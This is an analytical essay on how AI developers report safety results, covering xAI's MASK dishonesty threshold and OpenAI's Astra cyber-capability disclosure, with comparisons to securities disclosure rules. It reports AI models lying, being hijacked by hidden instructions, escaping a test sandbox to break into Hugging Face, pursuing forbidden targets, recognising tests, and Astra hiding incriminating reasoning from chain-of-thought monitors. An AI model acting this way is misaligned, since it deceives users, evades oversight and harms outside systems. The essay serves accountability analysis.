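| Grok 4 | 43% | 39.9–46.1% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 69.1–74.7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% | 43.9–50.1% | Pass | Fail, narrowly | Fail |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | 42.9–49.1% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 45.9–52.1% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

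Four of the five models pass xAI's rule. Two would have passed if the rule had required the whole interval to be below 50 percent. Only Grok 4 would have passed with a limit of 45 percent, and none would have passed with a limit of 40 percent.

### A re-marked test and no limit

xAI kept the limit when SB 53 arrived. The Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that xAI (2025) updated on 30 December to comply with the law contains the same sentence about MASK. Once the law took effect two days later, the limit was legally binding on xAI, assuming the company counted as a large frontier developer.

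xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports dishonesty rates of 27 percent for Grok 4.20, which is far from the threshold, and 43 percent for Grok 4. But xAI obtained the new figure on "a modified version" of MASK and did not describe the modification, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The score also covers only one of the model's two modes. xAI left out the other, in which several copies of Grok work together, because MASK replaces instructions that the copies need.

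xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 lied less because it had become better at following instructions. The same skill had a cost. In xAI's audit of the model's behaviour, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32 percent of cases when the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4.

xAI then dropped the limit. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June does not mention MASK or set any numerical threshold. xAI commits to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Such a judgement can account for things a single score misses, including the weaknesses of MASK. But an outsider who sees a score of 71.9 percent can no longer conclude from it that xAI has broken its rule.

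xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 has the date 14 July. If xAI published no earlier version, the card was six days late under SB 53. It gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent, which xAI calls "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

That score comes from another variant of the test, MASK-Rectified, in which xAI no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. There is a reasonable argument for this change, since an actor who delivers a false line is not lying, and a model that writes a misleading press release on request may be closer to acting than to deceiving the person who asked.

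Ren and colleagues had already tried to address this problem by leaving out obvious fiction and clear role-play, and keeping scenarios in which the text could plausibly mislead real people. A false press release can deceive its readers whether or not the model treats the task as role-play. GPT-4o's admissions don't show whether it was lying or playing a part, because an actor would also admit that the line was false.

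xAI could have shown the effect of the change by scoring the same model under both sets of rules. It published only the new score, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 49 percent to 0.67 percent is due to more honest behaviour. Companies create a similar difficulty when they leave certain costs out of an adjusted profit figure.

The next model, Grok 4.6, did worse, with a rate of 1.9 percent on MASK-Rectified in xAI's *Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August and revised five days later. The list of revisions shows that xAI corrected the MASK result but doesn't give the original figure. If the test still has 1,000 questions, the increase from about 7 lies to 19 is larger than chance would usually produce, though both numbers are small. xAI may have a newer score, since Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* already lists Grok 4.7.

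### Choices that shape a score

The Grok cards illustrate several choices that any developer makes when designing a safety metric, starting with what to measure. *Safetywashing* (2024), by several of the researchers who later built MASK, compared safety tests with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many safety tests rose with general ability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

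MASK avoids this problem. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that factual accuracy rose strongly with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A developer that called accuracy "honesty" could report progress with almost every larger model, even as its models' honesty scores fell.

Both xAI and Ren and colleagues divide the number of lies by all the questions, including those on which the model was evasive or had no clear belief, which lowers the reported rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 percent of questions, and no model in the comparison was plainly honest on more than 46 percent, so Claude lied on at least about 37 percent of the questions where it either lied or was plainly honest. xAI did not report how often Grok 4.1 Thinking was evasive. If it gave no usable answer on just 5 percent of questions, its rate on the rest would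 be 51.6 percent (49 / 95), which is over the limit.

Both denominators are valid. Dividing lies by all the questions measures how often a user would encounter a lie under similar conditions, while excluding evasions measures how often the model lies when it gives a definite answer.

In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI listed Grok 4's scores beside the new model's for dishonesty, flattery and overconfidence, most of which had improved. The table on malicious use includes no earlier models, but their scores appear in the older cards. On the AgentDojo test, hidden instructions hijacked Grok 4.20 in 33 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking and 2 percent for Grok 4. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out malicious tasks, the compliance rate rose from 14 percent for both older models to 30 percent for Grok 4.20.

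xAI may not have meant to hide anything, because its earlier cards also left older models out of this table, and the test conditions may have changed. The omission still made a large apparent decline easy to miss. A comparison can also be misleading when the older figure is wrong. xAI discovered while testing Grok 4.1 that it had run an earlier test of harmful requests only in English, although the test covered several languages. It disclosed the error and warned readers not to compare the new results with the old.

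It makes sense to test for a dangerous ability by drawing out a model's best performance, but it is less obvious what conditions to use when testing for a bad habit such as lying. xAI tested Grok 4 with a system prompt that told it to be honest. The company wrote that this prompt "sharply reduces" deception, but did not publish the score without the prompt.

When Ren and colleagues gave a similar instruction to two small Llama models, honesty rose by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Grok 4 is a very different model, but an effect of either size would mean that it lied more than half the time without the prompt. xAI had a good reason to include the prompt, since it was part of the product, but scores with and without it would have shown how much the result depended on a few sentences of instructions.

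A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem xAI acknowledges in its framework. In its audit of Grok 4.20, xAI found that the model said it was aware of being tested in 9 percent of cases, but cautioned that the model could have recognized other tests without saying so.

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the companies that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also found, by entering models on the real site, that a company could raise its best score even by submitting identical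 models.

The same method would work on a threshold. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that would each lie half the time in the long run, and their scores vary independently by the standard error above. Any one version has about a 27 percent chance of scoring 49 percent or lower. The chance that at least one of the ten does is

1 − 0.73^10 ≈ 0.96.

In practice the chance would probably be lower, because all ten would answer the same questions and their errors would overlap. There is no evidence that xAI chose its published scores this way. For Grok 4.1, it reported scores for both versions, including the one that barely passed.

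## OpenAI's early warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached Critical, the highest rating for cyberattack capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. SB 53 did not require a public report until the model's release 27 days later. The early announcement gave governments and security teams time to prepare, but it also made OpenAI the first to explain what the finding meant.

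The warning was one of several posts that summer about the hacking ability of OpenAI's models.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI published | Required by SB 53 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | No | Hugging Face's own account of 16 July |
| 7 August | Astra might have reached Critical | No | No scores or named tests |
| 21 August | A request that California strengthen SB 53 | No | The proposed wording |
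| 26 August | A full report on the Hugging Face incident | No | A separate report by two outside research groups |
| 1 September | Astra had reached Critical | No | Scores, but not the model |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra and its system card | Yes | The card and, for customers, the model |

### The Hugging Face disclosure

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to a chronology by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) volunteered that its models were responsible, although SB 53 apparently did not require it to disclose this.

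OpenAI published quickly once it understood what had happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The first account was incomplete, however. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. On 26 August it added that an internal team had seen models getting forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not understood how serious this was. Readers learned about the detection five weeks before they learned about the missed signs. OpenAI had described its July findings as preliminary, so it may not have known about those signs at the time.

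By late August, readers could also compare OpenAI's version with a report on the models' behaviour that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, published the same day.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI announced the Astra finding the day after reaching it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

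OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level of ability, but it gave no scores and named no tests. It promised that government agencies and safety organizations would test the model, without saying which ones or when. Readers could not check the finding, although they could later hold OpenAI to the safeguards it listed, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent.

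Alex Goryachev (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the finding or act on it. At most, the finding might have belonged in the next confidential summary of internal-use risks that OpenAI sends to California.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development. But the company chose to tell the public.

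OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the first figures on 1 September and changed the wording from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this version, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

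Those results were much stronger evidence than the August statement. But they applied to Astra with the special access OpenAI planned to give approved security teams. Ordinary customers would get a more restricted version.

OpenAI published reassuring results in the same post. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding systems. Sol went after them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

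OpenAI also said it would monitor Astra's chain of thought to catch unauthorized actions, but did not say that this monitoring had become less reliable. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the system card, listed this decline in reliability as the fifth of its seven main points. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

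Two days is a short delay, and OpenAI had said the card would contain more detail, but journalists were already writing about the safeguards. On 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quoted OpenAI's description of "monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity". Neither Axios nor its readers could have learned from OpenAI's post that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

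When OpenAI revised the card on 9 September, it explained that Astra's perfect record with the planted targets did not show that the model would respect every limit in real use, partly because the test covered only two kinds of target. A model can also pass every test by chance. If it misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour under the same conditions could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence, or about 1 percent after 300 tests.

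Readers therefore got the good results first, the decline in monitoring two days later, and the fuller caveats six days after that, but they never got a tier for loss of control.

### The request to strengthen SB 53

Between the first warning and the release, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

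Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's LinkedIn proposal. Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning behaviour that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. They would also need stronger protections to stop models from getting around the developer's own security controls.

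On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs also proposed a duty to notify victims. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that a developer should promptly send written notice to any organization whose security its models had bypassed, if the models had also accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

These rules would have applied to the Hugging Face incident, but they would not have required the August warning about Astra, because finding that a model can carry out an attack is different from catching it doing so. Even when the rules applied, the developer would have to notify the victim, but not necessarily the public. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that found a Critical capability in an unreleased model could wait until release to make the finding public.

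Lehane also endorsed four other California bills that the legislature had already passed. He was still calling for the notification rule, so California had evidently not adopted it by then.

The proposal could help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar argument about costs in its 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. It warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot", and asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules.

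Most start-ups would probably escape the new costs because they don't train frontier models, and Lehane wrote that frontier rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". The costs would fall mainly on OpenAI's smaller rivals at the frontier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation being monitored. That cost grows with a company's use of its models, so it does not by itself favour large companies. Security engineers and new test environments are more like fixed costs, which small companies find harder to afford, and OpenAI had already paid for much of what it needed.

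### Public warning and commercial advantage

People who defend computer systems need to know about a dangerous model before attackers can use it or a similar one. OpenAI gave them almost four weeks' notice. A White House official told Axios that the company had also voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. The public warning made OpenAI easier to criticize, because once it had said Astra might be Critical, it could hardly release the model without explaining its safeguards.

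OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. Goryachev praises the company for setting a threshold in advance and keeping to it when the result was inconvenient. But OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the pause does not show how much the Astra warning disrupted its work.

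OpenAI's openness may also have encouraged others to disclose. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's July disclosure. This fits the unravelling argument's prediction, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI's post prompted them.

A more sceptical reading is possible because OpenAI controlled the information. For 25 days the public had to rely on the company's own description of what Astra could do. OpenAI named no vulnerable products in its post, so defenders could prepare only in general ways. But it did tell potential customers that it had a model with exceptional hacking ability, which a security team might want to buy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

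The warning also changed what OpenAI was known for. In July it was known for models that had broken into someone else's systems, and by the end of August for slowing its own work for safety and advising California on how to regulate the industry. OpenAI could have achieved this using only true statements.

These readings differ more on OpenAI's motives than on the value of the warning. Even if the company acted entirely for profit, the public knew more on 7 August than if OpenAI had waited for the release. The better criticism is that the August post contained almost nothing outsiders could check, and that the September post described chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard without mentioning its decline.

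### Experiments on "stealing thunder"

Lawyers and psychologists use the phrase "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging information about yourself before someone else does. Experiments suggest that people judge someone less harshly for disclosing the information first.

*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested the tactic on mock jurors. In the first experiment, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence lawyer mentioned it before the prosecutor did. In the second experiment, 148 students heard a negligence case in which either the opposing lawyer or the witness himself revealed damaging evidence about the witness. In both experiments the evidence did less harm when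 the affected side revealed it first, apparently because doing so made that side more credible.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had committed malpractice. Some learned of it from a third party and others from the wrongdoer. Confessing first improved ratings of trustworthiness (r = 0.13), credibility (r = 0.09) and expertise (r = 0.08). These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the ratings.

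The benefit was larger when the wrongdoer explained the confession. In the main experiment, with 201 students, the politician's average trust rating on a nine-point scale was 3.76 when a committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. It rose to 5.63 when he also said why he was confessing, and to 5.73 when he instead described how he had found the problem. OpenAI gave both kinds of explanation in its August post, saying that transparency was important and that recent internal tests had revealed Astra's ability.

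In the main experiment, the politician's gain in credibility from a plain confession was small enough to be due to chance. The combined results did not confirm that explanations improved ratings of expertise.

The tactic also depends on the audience not recognizing it. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that it stopped working when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that the other side had used it on them. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, likewise found that it worked better for organizations when people were unaware of any attempt to persuade them. It did not make the crisis itself seem less severe.

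These experiments compare confessing with being exposed by someone else. The July disclosure fits that comparison only in part, because Hugging Face had already revealed the break-in. The Astra warning fits it even less, because OpenAI had done nothing wrong by building a capable model, no outsider seemed about to expose it, and the warning also advertised the model. The experiments therefore do not show what a company gains by publishing a finding four weeks before release instead of on release day.

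They cannot reveal OpenAI's motive either, because they measure how readers react to a disclosure, and readers may react the same way whether the company is sincere or calculating. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely. A sincere company would publish such a finding early 90 percent of the time, and a calculating one, knowing that early disclosure helps its reputation, would do so 80 percent of the time. When the observer sees an early disclosure, the chance that the company is sincere rises only to

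0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Early disclosure is weaker evidence of a company's sincerity the more the company expects to gain from it. The timing of findings that are bad for safety and have no sales value would be a better guide. One such finding is the decline in Astra's monitorability, which OpenAI published when the card was due, two days after the favourable results. That is only one example, and the company may simply have been saving the details for the card. Internal drafts of the 1 September post would be better evidence, because they could show whether anyone had proposed including the decline and why OpenAI left it out.

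## Company earnings and securities rules

Economists need many announcements to tell whether companies save bad news for times when fewer people are paying attention. American public companies have announced their profits every three months for decades, so economists have been able to study more than 100,000 announcements. They have found that companies do release worse results at certain times, but they disagree about whether investors pay less attention then.

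### Friday announcements

Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet tested the old suspicion that companies publish bad results on Fridays because the weekend distracts investors. An early draft of their study covered more than 100,000 earnings releases between January 1995 and June 2003, according to Slate's *Friday Night Blights* (2004). In their 2005 working paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, they reported that 60 percent of the share price movement following Friday announcements was delayed rather than immediate, compared with 40 percent for announcements on other weekdays. Trading volume was also 10 percent lower around Friday announcements. The *Journal of Finance* published a version of the research in 2009.

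Suppose a company's results justify a 5 percent fall in its share price. By those averages, the price would drop 3 percent at once and 2 percent later if the company announced them on a Tuesday, or 2 percent at once and 3 percent later if it announced them on a Friday. The total fall is the same, so a Friday announcement only delays part of it.

Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko suspected that share prices reacted less on Fridays because different companies announced then, not because of the day itself. In a simple example, half of all companies never announce on Fridays, and their shares move 4 percent on a given earnings surprise. The other half spread their announcements evenly over the week, and their shares move 2 percent whatever the day. The average movement is then 2 percent on Fridays and about 3.1 percent on other days, even though investors are equally attentive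 all week.

Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, describes how the three economists checked for this. They compared the Monday-to-Thursday announcements of companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with those of companies that had made none. If inattentive investors were the cause, the two groups should have drawn similar responses on those days. But the Friday companies got a weaker response on every weekday, whether they were announcing earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases or sales of new shares. Among the Friday companies alone, investors responded as strongly to Friday news as to other news.

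This objection to the original comparison is strong, but it may not settle the question for earnings. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021) write in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?* that the American effect disappears after the correction "except for earnings announcements", which conflicts with Vedrashko's account. They found no sign of Friday inattention in Australia, which they attribute to the country's continuous disclosure rules.

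### Evenings, busy days and short notice

Share prices measure attention indirectly. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) applied more direct measures to over 120,000 announcements. They counted news articles, internet searches and downloads from the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They also measured how quickly analysts revised their forecasts. The last row of the table compares profits with analysts' expectations.

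| | After trading hours | Busiest reporting days | Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer | Generally no difference |
| Speed of analysts' revisions | 7% slower | 4% slower | Generally no difference |
| Downloads from the SEC | 19% fewer | 30% fewer | Generally no difference |
| Google searches | No change | 2% fewer | Generally no difference |
| Average earnings surprise | 70% lower | 100% lower | 190% lower |

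A drop of more than 100 percent means the average surprise went from good to bad. Companies therefore released their worst news on Fridays, when attention was normal, and somewhat bad news in the evening and on busy days, when attention was lower.

Managers can usually choose when to announce earnings after seeing the results. Most companies finish closing their accounts within ten days of the end of the quarter, and 88 percent do not schedule the announcement until the quarter is over. In any given year, 81.6 percent of companies change the weekday of their announcement at least once. Most of these changes probably have routine causes, such as a conflict in the chief executive's schedule, but deHaan and colleagues point out that they help a manager with bad news change the day without attracting notice.

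Across about 55,000 announcements, companies with worse news gave less notice, and two of the four measures of attention were lower when notice was short. A company's share price tended to fall when it merely scheduled an announcement for a Friday, as if investors expected bad news. These investors were more suspicious than most of the students in the disclosure experiments.

Oddly, managers keep choosing a day that reveals their intent. deHaan and colleagues suggest that managers either misjudge investors' attention or have some other motive. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found that companies announced their worst earnings news on Friday evenings, and that insiders afterwards traded in the direction of the news. They concluded that only these Friday evening announcements showed managers acting opportunistically.

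Investors have money at stake, and the share price eventually reflects news they missed, but no similar mechanism exists for safety warnings. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) examined health regulators' alerts about drug side effects. People shared Friday alerts 34 percent less on social media, and journalists mentioned them in 23 to 66 percent fewer articles. Vedrashko's objection could apply here too, since regulators might issue their less important alerts on Fridays. Even so, an AI safety report is more like a drug alert than an earnings release, because a reader who misses it in the first few days may never go back to it.

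### What Form 8-K and Regulation FD leave free

A public company in the United States must file its quarterly report within 40 or 45 days of the end of the quarter, depending on the type of company. It must also file a Form 8-K, generally within four business days, after certain events, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor, the departure of the chief executive or an earnings announcement. The form puts the earnings announcement into the SEC's public database. Within the quarterly deadline, the company can choose the day and hour of the announcement and how much notice to give.

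For some events, the company also decides when the four days start. After a cyberattack, they start on the date the company concludes that the incident is material, and it must reach a conclusion without unreasonable delay. A developer has similar discretion under SB 53 to decide which modifications of a model are substantial.

The SEC adopted Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", in 2000 to stop companies from tipping off favoured analysts. A company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to analysts, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must give it to the public at the same time. If the company discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly, usually within 24 hours. It may still share the information with people who have agreed to keep it confidential, or withhold it from everyone.

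Securities rules tie earnings reports to the end of each quarter, so a company can postpone bad news by weeks at most. An AI developer can postpone it for much longer by delaying a model's release, because the safety report is not due until then.

Regulation FD would need large exceptions to work for AI. If a developer discovers that its model can break into a popular browser, it should tell the browser's maker first, because telling everyone at once would help attackers. Developers have less reason to give anyone a head start when they find that a model has become harder to monitor. Telling an investor or a large customer early would give them an advantage without benefiting the public.

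In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the "rigidity" of the current rules prevents companies and investors from choosing the frequency that suits them, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. The semiannual report would have the same deadline as the quarterly one, 40 or 45 days. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that three organizations that represent or certify investment professionals told the SEC the change would widen information gaps and raise costs.

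The proposal was not yet final in September, though the law firm GableGotwals saw a "fair chance" that the SEC would adopt it by year-end. In *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026), the firm expects companies that switch to keep announcing earnings every quarter voluntarily. They would be in roughly the position of AI developers before SB 53. A company could skip the announcement after a bad quarter and hope that investors did not assume the worst.

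### How a loss becomes a profit

Companies can also choose which profit figure to announce. Standard accounting rules in the United States, called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), produce one figure. Many companies also publish an adjusted, or non-GAAP, figure that leaves out costs they consider unrepresentative. For example, a hypothetical company that lost $8 million last year under GAAP could report an adjusted profit of $15 million (both figures ignore tax).

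| | Standard accounts | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of goods sold | −50 | −50 |
| Salaries and running costs | −35 | −35 |
| Shares given to staff | −12 | Left out |
| Closing two offices | −8 | Left out |
| Legal settlement | −3 | Left out |
| **Profit or loss** | **−8** | **15** |

None of the adjusted figures is false, and the adjustments may be useful. An investor predicting next year's profit has good reason to ignore the cost of closing two offices if the company will not close any more. But if the company closes a few offices every year, the cost is a normal part of its business. Giving staff shares uses no cash, but it leaves the existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

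The SEC adopted two rules on adjusted figures in 2003. It was concerned that companies were using such figures to present a "rosier" picture, according to Cooley's *Non-GAAP Financial Metrics and Disclosures* (2025). One of the rules, Regulation G, applies to any adjusted figure a company makes public, including in a press release or on a conference call. The company must give the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which lists every step between the two numbers. In the example, the reconciliation would start with the loss of $8 million and add back $12 million for shares, $8 million for the offices and $3 million for the settlement, to reach $15 million. Regulation G also forbids an adjusted figure that misleads in its context, even if the company has reconciled it properly.

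Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K requires companies to present the GAAP figure "with equal or greater prominence" in documents they file with the SEC, as reproduced in Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators*, earnings releases must meet the same standard and also explain why management thinks the adjusted figure is useful. The invented company could not put "Adjusted profit of $15 million" in a headline and report its loss only on page four.

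According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the prominence rule attracted little debate when the SEC proposed it, and SEC staff published little guidance on it in the early years. Companies had to work out for themselves what "equal" meant. In May 2016 the staff gave examples of presentations that broke the rule. They have since told companies to start every reconciliation from the GAAP figure, according to Deloitte's *3.3 Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence*. Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes a letter in which the staff objected that a company had discussed its adjusted earnings before its net loss and asked it to reverse the order.

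The 2016 guidance also covered companies that change how they measure something instead of leaving a cost out. Suppose a customer pays $120 in January for a year's subscription. Standard accounting counts $10 a month as revenue. If a company counted all $120 in January, it would be using what the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2016) calls "individually tailored" revenue recognition, which could violate Regulation G.

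In December 2022, SEC staff warned that an adjusted figure could mislead if it excluded "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses" needed to run the business, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *SEC Updates Guidance for Non-GAAP Disclosures*. For example, a restaurant chain could not present its profit before rent as a measure of performance. The staff count an expense as recurring even if it occurs occasionally and irregularly, which makes repeated office closures hard to exclude. The SEC had first relied mainly on disclosure, but its staff later said that some figures are so misleading that even detailed disclosure would not cure them.

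### Enforcement and its effects

In an early case of selective adjustment, Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts announced quarterly earnings in 1999 that excluded a one-time charge of $81.4 million but included a one-time gain of $17.2 million, which it did not mention. The gain let the company beat analysts' forecasts, which it would otherwise have missed. In 2002 the SEC ordered the company not to break the law again but did not fine it.

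In 2018 the SEC fined the home security company ADT $100,000 for giving adjusted figures more prominence than the standard ones in two earnings releases. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this was the first case to enforce the prominence rule, which was then 15 years old. The fine was trivial for a company with revenue of more than $4 billion a year. In 2023 the technology services company DXC paid $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had inflated its adjusted profit by wrongly classifying ordinary expenses as one-time costs.

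Such cases are unusual. The SEC's staff have mainly worked through speeches, written guidance and letters to companies, according to Deloitte's *4.3 What Is a Potentially Misleading Non-GAAP Measure?*. In July 2025, for example, they asked the chipmaker Nvidia to justify leaving a $4.5 billion inventory charge out of its adjusted margin and earnings per share. The National Law Review reports that the SEC released the letter the following January. In such letters, the staff ask for an explanation without finding that the company did anything wrong. The letters take few resources, and because the SEC later publishes them, other companies learn which adjustments will attract attention. No California agency has a comparable routine for questioning how a developer presents a safety result.

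The rules seem to have improved adjusted figures without fully stopping companies from excluding ordinary expenses. In *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008), Kolev, Marquardt and McVay compared the costs that companies left out before and after the SEC intervened. A true one-off cost should not help to predict later profits, and by this test companies' exclusions improved overall. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted figures had been making some of the worst exclusions. However, the costs that companies labelled "special items" became less like true one-offs, which suggests that some managers moved ordinary expenses into that category.

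In December 2025 Heather Rosenberger, chief accountant of the SEC division that reviews company filings, said she hoped her staff could one day stop talking about adjusted figures, but that "we certainly are not there yet" (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Officials*). The proposal for half-yearly reports would leave Regulation G and Item 10(e) in force, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*.

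### Shamoon v. GM

Securities law also covers misleading words and pictures. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Investors who later sued say Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and that Cruise told the press the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. The video was real and the taxi did stop, but anyone given only this information would have misunderstood what happened.

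Cruise told some regulators the truth but withheld the full video from others. It described the dragging publicly on 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits. Judge Shalina Kumar ruled in March 2025 that the investors could pursue their claims about the crash against Cruise and Vogt. She did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud, because she had to assume that the investors' allegations were true (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw).

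*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, by the lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), overstates how decisive Cruise's reports to regulators were. It says the court used them as a benchmark and found that Cruise's public account fell short. Cruise did not dispute that its statements were misleading, so the judge mainly had to consider whether it had misled people knowingly. She relied heavily on an internal investigation, which found that Vogt had insisted on approving every video and statement. Cruise's dealings with regulators also counted against it, because she saw no legitimate reason to keep the dragging from some of them.

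The investors also challenged several descriptions of Cruise's technology, with mixed results.

| Description | Could it have been false? | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Level 4" autonomy | Yes | An industry standard defines the term, and the cars allegedly did not meet it |
| "Fully driverless" | No | In context it meant that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true |
| "The human out of the loop" | Yes | Staff were allegedly helping to operate the cars remotely |
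| "Safer than a human driver" | No | The investors gave no figures for human drivers |

The industry standard requires a Level 4 car to handle all the driving within its intended conditions and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic and that remote staff directed them 2 to 4 percent of the time. If so, the cars did not meet the publicly available definition of Level 4.

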